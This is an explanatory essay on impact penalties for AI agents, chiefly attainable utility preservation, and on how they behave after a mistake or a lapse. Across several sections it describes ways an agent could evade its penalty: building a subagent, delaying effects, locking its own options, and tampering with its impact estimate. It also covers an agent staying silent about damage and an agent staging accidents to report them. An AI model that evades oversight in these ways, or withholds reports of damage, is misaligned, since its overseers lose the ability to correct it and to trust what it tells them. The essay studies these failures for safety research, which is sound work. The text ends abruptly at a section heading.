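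After Alex Turner published *Towards a New Impact Measure* in 2018, critics and defenders of attainable utility preservation disagreed about whether a low-impact agent should repair the damage from a costly mistake or be shut down. The critics wanted repair. They distrusted any safeguard that fails badly if it stops working even once, because an agent that runs long enough will probably make at least one error. A *lapse* is a period in which the penalty is absent, wrong or ignored before it applies again. If the chance of a lapse is one in a thousand at each step, the chance of at least one is 63% after 1,000 steps and more than 99% after 5,000.

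### Preserving errors and reducing them

After the flood, the stepwise inaction baseline compares the room with one that is also flooded, so the penalty treats the water as normal. The critics described this as preserving an error, since the actual world stays as different from the world without the mistake as it was just after the mistake. The starting-state and initial inaction baselines still compare the room with a dry one, so they reward the agent for removing the water.

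The critics compared this with two ways of teaching a robot to walk. In imitation learning, the robot copies what a person would do in each situation. A small copying error puts it in a position the person is rarely in, where it has fewer examples to copy, so its next error is likely to be larger and to take it somewhere even more unusual. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh also describe how small errors in predicting actions compound until the robot reaches states it has never seen and cannot recover from. A robot rewarded for moving forward tends to be more stable, because moving forward still earns the reward when the robot is in an unusual position.

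The critics objected that a stepwise penalty does nothing to shrink errors, not that it amplifies them as imitation does. As a rough illustration, suppose an error opens a gap of 10 and each step multiplies the gap by k. With k = 1.5, as for the imitating robot, the gap is about 76 after five steps. With k = 1, as under the stepwise baseline, it is still 10. With k = 0.5, as under a baseline that rewards gradual repair, it is about 0.3. The difference matters more if the agent errs repeatedly. Ten well-spaced errors of 10 in the same direction leave a gap of 100 if k = 1, but the gap never gets much above 10 if k = 0.5.

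The forum post *test cases for impact regularisation methods* lists situations for testing these designs, two of which begin after the agent has already acted. In the first, the agent has knocked over one of two vases in its way. It should still walk around the second and not "fail with abandon". A stepwise penalty passes this test because the second vase is intact in the comparison world, so breaking it would incur a full new penalty. An unreachability penalty measured from the starting state fails because it is already at its maximum.

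The second situation is the half-built nuclear reactor, where a stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to add the safety features. After a mistake, an agent with this penalty will therefore avoid further damage but have no reason to deal with the damage it has already done.

### The argument for stopping

The defenders replied that a harmful mistake shows the agent's model of the world is unreliable, because the agent failed to predict either the effect or people's objection to it. If the model is still wrong, the agent's repair plan deserves no more trust than its original plan did. An agent with a reason to make repairs might act, make matters worse and act again, doing and undoing things on any scale. A stepwise AUP agent is penalized once for an effect and gains nothing by offsetting it afterward. If its penalty also counts gains in ability and it predicts far enough ahead, it lets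 people switch it off, and they can do the repair.

This arrangement also avoids the unanswered question of how a penalty that favors repair could pick out the effects worth repairing without relying on human values. When the defenders raised it, the critics had no answer, and the discussion left the critics less hopeful that any sensible impact measure exists.

Shutting an agent down partway through a plan is a good idea only if the plan is *shutdown-safe*, meaning that stopping it midway does no great harm. According to *Towards a New Impact Measure*, AUP favors such plans because it calculates the penalty for each action as if the agent will do nothing for a long time afterward. One of the post's grid worlds tests this by having the agent cross a dog's path without running it over. The AUP agent waited to enter the dog's path until near the end of its plan, when it would not be penalized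 for standing still there.

The defenders also doubted that serious mistakes would be common. A crude agent would not know how to do anything drastic on purpose, and an agent capable of planning something drastic would have a good enough model to foresee the result. It would only need to predict that an effect is *big*, which is easier than predicting that people will dislike it. The post considers it "not very likely" that a poor model would lead to large effects, unless someone first puts the agent near the means of causing them. It recommends starting the agent with a tiny impact budget and raising it only until the agent becomes useful.

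These precautions make costly mistakes rarer and smaller, but they don't change what the agent does after making one. A shutdown-safe plan also doesn't help once the agent has caused damage during a lapse.

The critics agreed that if people come to switch the agent off, and it learns from this that it did something bad, it should do nothing and let them fix things. But they worried that people who don't understand what has happened may take a long while to switch it off, and that until then the agent treats the damage as normal.

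### Counting past penalties

The revised AUP, which subtracts past penalties from every plan except pure inaction, can make an agent stop after a heavily penalized action. A plan's value for the agent's task lies between 0 and 1, and the agent divides penalties by its impact budget to put them in the same units. In the post's button example, each press incurs a penalty of 0.1 and the agent expects it to earn 0.5. After four failed presses, another press is worth 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0. After five, it is worth −0.1, so the agent stops.

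Past penalties count equally against every plan that contains an action, so they can change whether the best of those plans is better than doing nothing, but not which of them is best. If the agent has a past penalty of 0.3, it will keep working as long as the rest of its task is worth more than 0.3 plus any new penalties. If its past penalties exceed 1, it will do nothing, because no task is worth more than 1 and inaction is never worth less than 0.

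The agent then stays idle until the end of the current *epoch*, when the record of past penalties resets to zero. The post gives 100 years as an example of an epoch's length. If nobody has repaired the damage by then, the agent starts again with no recorded penalties and a stepwise baseline that includes the damage.

A separate safeguard stops the agent if it is certain that people will shut it down before the epoch ends, whatever it does. In that case, none of its actions can affect what it will be able to attain later, so even the small reference act of making one paperclip has a long-term penalty of zero. The post treats this zero as a warning sign and gives every action a penalty of 1.01, which no task can outweigh. The post also suggests that the agent signal when it enters this mode, so that people can take it offline at once.

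The past-penalty rule has a gap because the agent records each penalty as it calculated it at the time. An agent that did not foresee the flood recorded almost no penalty for it, so the rule won't stop that agent. An agent that took a known 1% risk of a penalty of 10 recorded about 0.1, whether or not the flood happened. The rule therefore restrains an agent that knowingly did something big much more than one that did the same thing by mistake. Yet the defenders' main reason for stopping an agent was that its model had proved wrong.

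The defenders considered having the agent recalculate its past penalties as its model improved. The penalties would then include the flood. But recalculation can also lower a past penalty, which might allow a stopped agent to start acting again. The critics preferred to compare the agent's whole history with a world in which it had done nothing since it was first switched on. This initial inaction baseline rewards the agent for draining the storeroom, but also for putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

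### One lapse in numbers

None of the seven grid worlds in *Towards a New Impact Measure* turns the penalty off and on again, so the following example is invented to show what each design would reward. An agent is moving crates through a storeroom. At step 1 the penalty is off, and the agent takes a shortcut that breaks a pipe and floods the room, causing damage of size 10. The penalty returns at step 2 and applies for ten steps, with a weight of 1 and no discounting.

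The agent can now stop, finish moving the crates, or drain the room at step 2 and still finish moving the crates in time. Moving the crates earns 8 points and changes nothing else that the penalty measures. Draining the room removes all the damage, and nobody else touches the water. The table shows the agent's total from step 2 onward.

| Penalty | Stops | Finishes, leaves the flood | Drains the room, then finishes |
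|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state or initial inaction, every step | −100 | −92 | 8 |
| Initial inaction, final state only | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Stepwise, losses and gains | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| Stepwise, losses only | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Stepwise, losses and gains, with the flood among past penalties | 0 | −2 | −12 |
| Stepwise, losses and gains, with past penalties but no record of the flood | 0 | 8 | −2 |

In the first row, the comparison world has a dry room, so the agent loses 10 points for every step its own room is wet. It gains 100 points by draining the room.

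With the stepwise baseline, leaving the water alone adds no penalty. Draining it adds a 10-point penalty if the penalty covers both gains and losses, and none if it covers only losses.

The final-state penalty is designed to subtract 10 points when the agent floods the room and add them back when it removes the flood. Because the penalty was off at step 1, the agent never lost the 10 points, but it still gains 10 for removing the flood. It ends with 18 points, whereas an agent that never flooded the room would have 8. The lapse therefore rewards the agent for causing damage and then repairing it, and an agent that could bring about such lapses would have a reason to repeat them.

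Past penalties make the agent stop only if the penalty for the flood was recorded, which depends on how the penalty failed at step 1. If the agent calculated the penalty correctly but a fault kept it from affecting the agent's choice, the recorded penalty is 10 and the agent stops. If the calculation itself failed, the recorded penalty is 0 and the agent resumes moving crates despite the flood.

The figures in the third column apply only if the agent can drain the room. Suppose it is wrong about the drains, and its attempt at step 2 raises the damage from 10 to 15. Under the initial inaction baseline, it would then lose 135 points by leaving the room alone for the remaining nine steps, compared with 90 if the damage had stayed at 10, so the failed repair gives it more incentive to try again. Because the agent acts on what it predicts and not on what will actually happen, this could lead to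 the doing and undoing that the defenders feared.

### Accidents that don't discredit the agent's model

The defenders' argument is strongest if the accident is evidence that the agent has a bad model. The critics pointed out that many accidents aren't. An agent with a good model may take a reasonable action that has an unlikely consequence, a motor in its arm may malfunction, or an earthquake may strike, whether or not the agent predicted it. The critics thought the agent should still try to limit the damage in such cases.

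An accident is evidence that the agent's model is faulty only to the extent that a faulty model makes such an accident more likely. Suppose people initially think there is a 90% chance that the model is sound. Suppose also that the agent repairs a flood successfully 95% of the time if its model is sound and 30% of the time if it is faulty. Before anything goes wrong, they should expect a repair to succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885.

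Now suppose the agent causes a flood, which happens to 1% of agents with sound models and 20% of agents with faulty ones. The chance that its model is sound falls to

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.009 / 0.029, or about 31%

and the chance of a successful repair falls to about 50%. An earthquake is equally likely whichever kind of model the agent has. If an earthquake broke the pipe, the chance of a successful repair therefore stays at 88.5%. With these invented figures, the defenders are right to lose confidence in an agent that caused its own flood, and the critics are right that an earthquake is no reason to lose it.

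If a broken motor caused the accident, the agent may still have a perfect model of the room, but it would have to make the repair with the same faulty arm. A repair makes sense only if the agent knows about the fault and can work around it.

The baselines do not match these distinctions. Only the starting-state baseline reduces damage from natural disasters. The critics said that a stepwise penalty preserves such damage, and they expected the initial inaction baseline to reduce it too. But an earthquake also happens in a world where the agent never acted, so the comparison world under that baseline contains the same damage. The next table shows what each baseline does when the deviation measure counts both losses and gains.

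| Source of the change | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own action | rewards reversing it | rewards reversing it | penalizes reversing it |
| An earthquake | rewards reversing it | penalizes reversing it | penalizes reversing it |
| Something people did on purpose | rewards reversing it | penalizes reversing it | penalizes reversing it |

No baseline distinguishes the earthquake from people's deliberate actions. If a penalty makes an agent clean up after earthquakes, the same penalty would also make it knock sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

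The defenders thought a low-impact agent should not be expected to protect people from disasters, because doing so is a large effect. They suggested using the agent as a technical adviser to help people design a system better suited to that task. The critics wanted penalties to be usable more widely, wherever a goal might have an extreme solution its designers had not foreseen. They also thought preventing a disaster is different in kind from causing one, since prevention keeps the world roughly as it was.

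One of the critics' examples was an earthquake on the San Andreas fault that disrupts the engineers in San Francisco who supervise the agent. The plan to stop the agent and clean up after it then fails, because it depends on those engineers.

AUP adds a further difficulty because supervisors limit what an agent can achieve. If the earthquake would remove them and the agent protects them, it will be able to achieve less than if it had done nothing, and AUP penalizes the difference. The defenders conceded this for a disaster on that scale. They had been thinking of a remote, local disaster that would hardly affect the agent's own abilities, and expected an AUP agent to be able to help with that.

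### Telling people about the damage

People can only stop the agent and clean up if they know that something is wrong. The simplest way for the agent to help is to send them a message. But suppose a caretaker will only learn of the flood if the agent reports it, and will then drain the storeroom. The message changes the outcome by 10, as much as draining the room would. With a stepwise penalty on losses and gains, an agent that finishes its task ends with 8 − 10 = −2 points if it sends the message and 8 if it keeps quiet.

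The critics argued that an AUP agent would not report a natural disaster if the agent expected people to deal with it only after a warning. They also argued that a budget large enough to let the agent warn of a disaster would let it cause one, because both acts change the future by the same amount in opposite directions.

The defenders answered that an agent whose task is to protect people from disasters earns nothing extra by causing them. It would also avoid harmful acts that made people more likely to shut it down, since AUP penalizes changes in the chance of shutdown. The critics found neither reply sufficient, because designers add a penalty in case the task unexpectedly rewards something terrible. They added that the threat of shutdown deters only what people would notice, which may not be much if they can't see how the agent makes its decisions. The defenders thought that even a modest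 chance of getting caught might be enough to deter the agent.

Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to report a flood it caused, because its penalty falls once the room is dry, no matter who drained it. It has no such reason to report earthquake damage.

Designers who want stepwise agents to report accidents could exempt messages from the penalty, but an agent could then have large effects by persuading people to cause them. Designers could instead reward reports, but each reward would have to exceed the penalty for the change the report brings about. If the reward also exceeded the total penalty for causing an accident and reporting it, the agent could gain by creating accidents to report, like the agents in earlier reinforcement learning work that made messes in order to clean them up.

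### When repair is worth the risk

The following calculation is an illustration, with invented figures for the harm to people and not for the agent's penalty. A flood does 10 points of harm every hour. People notice it after d hours and fix it at once. The agent can make one immediate attempt at a repair, which succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, it adds harm F, and the flood continues until people arrive. The expected harm is

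- 10d if the agent stops
- (1 − p) × (10d + F) if it attempts the repair.

The attempt is better when p exceeds F / (F + 10d). The table gives this threshold for several values of d and F.

| Time until people act | A failed repair adds 10 | A failed repair adds 100 | A failed repair adds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 hours | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 100 hours | 1% | 9% | 50% |

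The chance of success needed to justify a repair depends only on the ratio between the harm of a failed repair and the harm of waiting. If people act within an hour and a failed repair adds 100 points of harm, the agent should stop unless it is more than 91% likely to succeed. An agent that caused its own flood (50% likely to succeed) falls well short of this threshold, and one responding to an earthquake (88.5%) falls just short. If people take 10 hours, the threshold is 50%, so the earthquake agent should attempt the repair, while the choice makes almost no difference for the flood agent. If they take 100 hours, the threshold is 9% and both agents should try.

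This assumes a single attempt. An agent with a faulty model might try again every hour and fail each time. At 100 points of harm per failure, ten hours of attempts would add 1,000 points to the 100 that the flood causes on its own. If designers allow repairs at all, limiting the number of attempts would prevent most of this harm.

It also matters who estimates p. An agent with a faulty model may not know the model is faulty. Suppose it believes it has a 95% chance of success when the true figure is 30%. It would attempt the repair in eight of the nine cases in the table, although this is the better choice in only three of them. People who doubt the agent's judgment therefore can't leave the decision to it, unless waiting would do so much harm that even a 30% chance of success is worth taking.

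Reporting the flood and then stopping often leads to less harm than attempting a repair or stopping silently. Suppose people would need 10 hours to notice the flood themselves but only one hour after a message, and a failed repair adds 100 points of harm. The expected harm is 100 points if the agent stops silently, 100 if the agent that caused the flood attempts a repair, and 23 if the earthquake agent does. If the agent sends a message and then stops, the harm is 10. The message doesn't help if the site is too remote for anyone to come sooner, or if the earthquake has incapacitated the people who would respond. In other cases, the message does more than anything else to make stopping safe, but stepwise AUP with gains counted, the design that most reliably lets people switch the agent off, penalizes the agent for sending it.

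## How can the penalty fail, and what does the agent do then?

After a mistake, an agent will stop, repair the damage or report it only if its penalty is still working. The penalty can fail because its weight is wrong, because it compares the world with an unsuitable alternative, because the agent's model of the world is mistaken, or because the agent evades it. Depending on the failure, the agent becomes either idle or about as dangerous as it would be without a penalty. Idleness is usually safer, but not when the agent is driving a car.

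### The wrong weight

Every design needs a weight that determines how much the penalty counts relative to the task reward. If the weight is too high, no action is worth its penalty and the agent does nothing. If it is too low, the agent does what it would have done without the penalty.

Designers could start with a very high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. Designers might lower the weight a million times while the agent does nothing, and the next reduction might skip the safe range. Lindner and colleagues note that this can happen with any fixed step size.

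Alex Turner, under his forum name, worked out when a safe range exists. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, gives each plan a utility u between 0 and 1 and an impact I, and has the agent choose the plan with the highest value of

u − I / R

R is the permitted impact, so a higher R means a lower weight on the penalty. A plan with more utility and more impact than another scores higher once R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility.

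Suppose the agent can do nothing, carry out an ordinary plan with utility 0.5 and impact 1, or carry out a catastrophic plan with utility 1 and impact 10. The ordinary plan beats doing nothing once R exceeds 1 / 0.5 = 2. The catastrophic plan beats the ordinary plan once R exceeds (10 − 1) / (1 − 0.5) = 18.

| Impact of the catastrophic plan | Agent does nothing | Agent chooses the ordinary plan | Agent chooses the catastrophic plan |
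|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | R below 2 | R from 2 to 18 | R above 18 |
| 3 | R below 2 | R from 2 to 4 | R above 4 |
| 1.5 | R below 1.5 | never | R above 1.5 |

In the last row, the measure correctly gives the catastrophic plan a higher impact than the ordinary one, but no weight makes the agent choose the ordinary plan. A hard limit on impact would work better here. If the agent could choose only plans with an impact of at most R, it would choose the ordinary plan for any R from 1 up to 1.5. A commenter under the post preferred a limit for a related reason, arguing that enough utility can outweigh any penalty. Turner replied that utility in this setting cannot exceed 1.

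The post also proves that the two thresholds are at least a factor of 10 × 0.3 = 3 apart whenever every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in utility by at least 0.3. Designers who start with a low enough R and raise it by half each time will then reach a reasonable plan before a catastrophic one. TurnTrout suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip and adding that amount each time.

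Designers would still need to notice when the agent leaves the safe range. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't, so a plan that looks reasonable to them may not be. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, which could affect later AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. If the AI can predict such effects, there may be no safe weight for the penalty, and the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

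The 2018 version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) ties the weight to a unit, the measured impact of making one paperclip, so a wrong measurement is another way for the weight to go wrong. With a budget of 100 units and a unit of 0.001, an action with the largest possible penalty of 1 takes 1 / (100 × 0.001) = 10 points from the agent, far more than any task is worth. A mistaken reading of 0.02 would reduce that loss to half a point. To prevent this, the design gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action the agent expects to raise the unit. Designers can also measure 50 similar small acts and use the lowest reading above zero, including readings from earlier steps. This protects against high readings, but a single reading that is far too low would keep the agent idle from then on.

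If the unit is exactly zero, the agent does nothing, as it does when it is certain that people will shut it down. Making a paperclip would not affect what an all-powerful agent that could reverse any change could later achieve, so its unit would be zero and it would also do nothing.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces the tuned weight with a fixed ranking that puts low impact above the task, which makes the agent more likely to do nothing than to cause harm. With the weights from the earlier example, 5 for impact and 1 for a task reward between −1 and 1, the agent can gain at most 2 points on its task, so it refuses any action that lowers its impact score by more than 0.4, however useful.

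### The wrong comparison

Most designs treat doing nothing as safe. But if an agent driving a car does nothing on a bend, the car crashes, and the penalty can then be lower for crashing than for steering.

Suppose an agent takes over a moving car with two bends left before its destination. It earns 150 points for arriving and loses 100 each time it changes whether the car will crash. The penalty uses a stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts and counts both gains and losses. At each bend, the car crashes if the agent does nothing, so steering incurs the penalty. Steering around both bends would leave the agent with 150 − 200 = −50 points, while doing nothing and crashing would leave it with 0, so it prefers to crash. A higher penalty weight makes this preference stronger.

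If the penalty counts only losses, the agent can steer without penalty, but it has little reason to avoid lesser damage such as spilled coffee.

The initial inaction baseline works for a trip that starts from a parked car, because in the comparison world the car stays parked and undamaged. Lindner and colleagues point out that it fails if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, because the car would also crash if the agent did nothing. The starting-state baseline would penalize the crash, but it also gives the agent a reason to interfere with changes it did not cause.

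Lindner and colleagues warn that writing a safe default for each task takes experts time and isn't always possible. They consider this an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties in tasks that need continuous control. Another suggestion is to compare the agent's behaviour with what people expected it to do. People expect a driver to keep steering, so steering would incur no penalty. But someone would still have to work out what people expect in each situation.

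The comparison can also fail because the world is *chaotic*: tiny differences now lead to very different futures. Suppose a penalty adds up changes in 1,000 weather readings, each of which is high on 10% of days. The agent compares a simulated future in which it crosses a room with one in which it stands still. Even crossing the room eventually makes the weather in the two futures unrelated, so a given reading differs with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Crossing the room therefore scores about 180, and breaking a vase on the way raises the score to about 181.

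If the agent's task is worth 50 points, it will cross the room only if the weight is below 50 / 180, or about 0.28. At that weight, breaking the vase loses it only another 0.28 points, so it will break the vase to save a little time. The penalty therefore either keeps the agent idle or barely restrains it. Lindner and colleagues expect this problem whenever everyday actions such as moving have chaotic effects. It matters less if only rare actions, such as firing a weapon, have these effects, because the agent can work without taking those actions. Better prediction makes the problem worse, since an agent with a powerful physics engine will find more differences between the two futures.

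Comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, avoids much of this. Each reading has a 10% chance of being high whether or not the agent moves, so the difference is zero, while the vase still counts in full. Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach in 2021 but knew of no working version. One drawback is that an agent that isn't penalized for unpredictable effects has no reason to avoid causing them.

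Measures based on ability vary in how well they handle chaos. Relative reachability does badly if it counts exact states of the world, because once the weather has changed, the agent can no longer reach almost any of the states it could have reached by standing still. AUP does better if its auxiliary goals concern things such as intact vases, which the agent can protect in any weather. If the goals are random and defined over every detail of the world, the positions of air molecules could dominate the penalty.

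### The wrong model

In every design, the agent calculates the penalty from its own predictions. If it overestimates its impact, it does less than it safely could. If it underestimates its impact, it can cause harm with little penalty.

Suppose a shortcut would earn the agent 3 extra points but has a 40% chance of breaking a pipe, which carries a penalty of 10 points. An agent with an accurate model expects an average penalty of 4 points, so it avoids the shortcut. An agent whose model puts the chance at 10% expects an average penalty of only 1 point, so it takes the shortcut.

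Choosing among many plans makes such errors more harmful, because an agent that searches for low penalties favors plans whose penalties its model has missed. Suppose an agent considers 200 equally useful plans, each with a true penalty of 10, and its model has an independent 1% chance of missing each penalty. The chance that at least one plan appears to have no penalty is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, in which case the agent will choose such a plan.

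Learning more about the world doesn't necessarily solve this. Naiff and Goel warn that as an agent revises its model of the world, its concept of impact may drift away from what people mean by the word. They compare this to someone who loses their faith and stops thinking private blasphemy matters.

The agent may also have a reason to distort its model. Suppose a job is worth 8 points and has a penalty of 10. If the agent first altered the part of itself that predicts impact so that it always predicted none, it could keep all 8 points. Naiff and Goel think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a false impact estimate frees the agent to pursue its goals in the real world, while a false reward signal only raises its score.

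Armstrong and Levinstein consider the counterargument that an AI committed to low impact should not make this alteration, because it should make sure that its future versions are committed to low impact too. They do not find this fully reassuring. The argument requires the penalty to account for what the AI will do after altering itself. An inaction rollout does not, because it assumes that the agent will alter itself and then do nothing, which looks harmless.

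If designers define the estimate as whatever number a particular box outputs, the AI can physically change the box. Armstrong and Levinstein would instead define the estimate abstractly, but they note that the AI might still change how it processes information before the estimate begins.

One possible safeguard is a separate classifier that learns from people's judgments of what counts as high impact. Naiff and Goel suggest training it after the agent has learned its world model, so that later changes to the model don't distort the concept. They add that the agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Designers can also make the classifier overestimate impact, since overestimates only make the agent less useful.

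### Evasion through a subagent

A *subagent* is an agent that another agent builds and leaves to act by itself. Stuart Armstrong, Levinstein's co-author, showed in a series of forum posts that an agent can use a subagent to have a large impact with little or no penalty. The subagent may then be dangerous even while the original agent is idle.

His first example, in a post titled *Appendix*, takes place in a long corridor. The agent earns a reward once a robot stands on a blue button at the far end. Squares along the way permanently give a robot the ability to teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The penalty is AUP with one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

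With γ = 0.9, this auxiliary goal is worth about 0.73 (0.9³) when the agent is two steps from a teleporter and 0.81 (0.9²) when it is one step away. The agent starts two steps away. If the weight is high enough, it zigzags down the corridor so that it always stays two steps from a teleporter, and up to this point the penalty works as intended.

Now suppose the agent can build a second robot from parts lying nearby. It stays two steps from a teleporter while it builds, so the value of its auxiliary goal stays at 0.73 and it incurs no penalty. The second robot then walks to the teleporter and teleports to the blue button. If building takes five steps and the second robot needs three more, the reward is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, compared with 0.12 if the agent had walked for 20 steps. The agent programs the second robot to help or hinder the agent just enough to keep the agent's auxiliary value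 unchanged.

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that the stepwise inaction baseline fails completely here. After building the subagent, the agent does nothing. The baseline is the state that would follow if the agent did nothing, so in a world without chance events it is the same as the actual state. The penalty is therefore zero under any deviation measure, whatever the subagent does.

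Inaction rollouts restore part of the penalty. A commenter on the post pointed out that a rollout predicts what a subagent will do, so the agent can incur a penalty when it builds the subagent. This works only if the auxiliary goals reward results that any robot could bring about and the subagent would bring about at least one of them. Armstrong answered that the penalty for building a subagent might still be lower than the penalty for any other useful plan. He added that rollouts effectively create an initial inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent.

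With an initial inaction baseline, the result depends on whether the deviation measure is *indexical*, meaning it refers to the agent's own abilities. Twenty billion questions is not indexical because it measures the state of the world. If a subagent changes the Shanghai stock exchange, the penalty rises as much as if the agent had done it.

Relative reachability and AUP are indexical. For any auxiliary goal, let

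- B be its value in the comparison world
- V be the highest value the agent can reach, given how the subagent will respond
- W be the highest value the agent and the subagent could reach if both tried.

W is never less than V, because the pair can always do what the agent and its subagent would have done. A penalty on losses is max(B − V, 0), and replacing V with W cannot increase it. So a penalty that stops the agent from losing abilities also stops the pair from losing them.

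A penalty on gains is max(V − B, 0), and here W can be much larger than V. If B and V are both 0.4 and W is 0.9, the agent incurs no penalty, although the pair has gained 0.5. The penalty still limits what the pair does, because the value they actually reach cannot exceed V, but it no longer limits what they are able to do.

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Initial inaction baseline |
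|---|---|---|
| State of the world (twenty billion questions) | subagent removes the penalty | penalty still works |
| Agent's abilities, losses only (relative reachability) | subagent removes the penalty | penalty still works |
| Agent's abilities, gains only | subagent removes the penalty | subagent removes most of the penalty |
| Agent's abilities, losses and gains (AUP) | subagent removes the penalty | penalty on losses still works, but most of the penalty on gains disappears |

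To evade a penalty on gains, the agent has to give up control of its subagent, because the abilities of a subagent that obeyed every order would count as the agent's own. A penalty on losses gives the agent a reason to keep control. If the agent has to give its only pair of legs to the subagent, for example, it loses the ability to reach things unless the subagent takes its orders.

AUP penalizes both losses and gains, so the agent needs a subagent that obeys some orders but not others. Armstrong compares this to spending or dropping cash so that he carries little of it, while keeping a bank card so he could always get more.

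The obvious remedy is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but designers would then have to define a subagent. Armstrong's counterexample is a boulder that the agent sets rolling towards the blue button. The boulder serves the same purpose as a subagent, but it can't try to achieve anything, so it has no abilities to include in the penalty.

Relative reachability does better than AUP in this comparison, but Naiff and Goel caution that it still lets the agent gain power. A sufficiently powerful agent could change the world a great deal while keeping all its options open.

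The examples use simple worlds with one auxiliary goal, and a subagent that had to balance many goals would be harder to program. However, the subagent only needs to bring the penalty below that of other useful plans, not to zero. In a comment under *Appendix*, Turner called this the main remaining challenge in measuring impact.

He later proposed a version of AUP in which the agent's own task is the only auxiliary goal. A penalty can only lower a task's value, so the agent can never expect more from the penalized task than from the task alone. It therefore can't make itself better at the penalized task while appearing no better at the task alone. Critics replied that this version doesn't protect against ordinary side effects, because a broken vase doesn't affect most tasks.

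### Delaying effects and giving up options

An agent can also avoid a penalty by delaying an effect until after the period the penalty covers. With a rollout of nine steps, a machine that does its damage on the tenth step adds nothing to the penalty. Averaging over the whole discounted future removes the sharp cutoff, but later effects still count for less. With γ = 0.99, damage done 300 steps later adds about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) of the full penalty. The initial inaction baseline penalizes a delayed effect when it happens, unless the episode has already ended.

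The 2018 version of AUP looks ahead at least as far as the end of the current epoch, which might last 100 years. To evade the penalty, an agent would have to delay the damage beyond the period AUP considers. Longer rollouts make this evasion harder, but they also require the agent to predict further ahead.

Indexical penalties create a different problem called *time-inconsistency*, in which an agent would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. Armstrong showed that AUP can make an agent do this even when it doesn't intend to make the choices it rules out.

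Suppose the auxiliary goal is to press a red button seven steps away. The agent's route to its real goal takes eight steps, passing within three steps of the red button and ending seven steps from it. With γ = 0.9, the auxiliary goal is worth 0.9⁷, or 0.48, at the start and 0.9³, or 0.73, at the closest point. The agent incurs a penalty of 0.25 for approaching the red button and another 0.25 for moving away, for a total of 0.50.

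Now suppose the agent must turn south to press the red button, and it can lock its steering so that it can't turn south for the next 14 moves. It then can't press the button until move 15, so the value of the auxiliary goal falls to 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21. Locking the steering incurs a penalty of 0.48 − 0.21 = 0.27. After that, the agent can follow its route without further penalty, because wherever it stood, it would have to wait for the lock to open before it could press the button. It has reduced its total penalty from 0.50 to 0.27 by temporarily giving up an option it didn't plan to use.

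This happens because AUP measures what the agent could achieve with its best available actions, so the agent can lower the penalty by changing which actions are available. It can also happen with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, but not with twenty billion questions, which does not refer to the agent's options. Counting only losses also prevents it in this example, because the agent would lose 0.27 by locking its steering and 0.25 by leaving it free.

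Designers might sometimes welcome such restrictions, because an agent that keeps only the abilities it needs for its task could be safer. But the agent chooses restrictions that lower its measured impact, and these don't necessarily make it less dangerous.

### Checking that every action serves the task

Turner proposed countering most forms of evasion with intent verification, the extra penalty on actions that don't serve the agent's own task. The penalty is 1.01 and no task is worth more than 1, so the agent never takes such an action. The check would stop the agent from locking its steering, since that doesn't help it reach its goal, and from adding a timer to a machine just to delay the damage.

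In Armstrong's corridor, the check stops the agent from building the subagent, but it also stops the harmless walk, a zigzag down the corridor at a constant distance from the teleporters. The agent's fastest way to the blue button is to enter a teleporter two steps away. Neither building a subagent nor zigzagging makes this any faster, so both fail the check. Entering the teleporter passes but incurs a large AUP penalty, so the agent is likely to stay idle.

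Without teleporters, the agent can instead pass the check if the second robot is much faster than the first, because building it then improves the agent's prospects of reaching the blue button. Intent verification blocks actions whose only purpose is to lower the penalty, but it doesn't block building a dangerous subagent when that is also the best way to do the task. Similarly, it allows a fast production method that leaks waste after the rollout ends.

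Turner suggested that if designers can't divide behaviour into small enough actions, the agent should follow the plan that would be best without a penalty and stop when the plan's impact becomes too large. This avoids plans built around the penalty, but it may leave a job half done.

The check also discourages actions people would want, such as closing a door on the way to the store or reporting a flood while moving crates, because they don't help the agent with its task. Turner expected the check to stop the known forms of evasion but did not prove that it would.

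### Testing a penalty on a short-sighted agent

Testing a penalty on a powerful agent is dangerous because the penalty could fail catastrophically. One proposal is to test it on an agent that cares only about rewards in the next few steps, and to offer that agent a huge reward for something it cannot do without a large impact, such as blowing up the moon.

The agent normally earns between 0 and 1 point, but it would earn M points for blowing up the moon. It receives a reward only if its measured impact stays below 1. If the measure works, the agent cannot earn the M points and has no reason to try. If the agent finds a way that might fool the measure, it will try it when the chance of success exceeds 1/M, because its expected reward is then more than the 1 point it could otherwise earn at most.

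With M set to a million, the agent would try a plan with little more than a one-in-a-million chance of success. The attempt would almost certainly fail, and people could see that the measure had a flaw. An agent that cared about the distant future might wait for a better plan, so the test uses a short-sighted one.

The test assumes that the agent's chance of success rises gradually. If that chance jumped from one in a million to 90%, the agent's first attempt would probably succeed. Designers could reduce this risk by limiting how much the agent can observe, and therefore learn, at each step.

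A failed attempt to evade the penalty would be strong evidence against it, but seeing no attempt would be weaker evidence that it works. If the agent looks only ten steps ahead, the test can't reveal an evasion that benefits the agent only after 50 steps, such as building a subagent. If the penalty's weight is too high, the agent would also pass by doing nothing, so designers would need to check that it can still perform ordinary tasks.

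### How the designs compare

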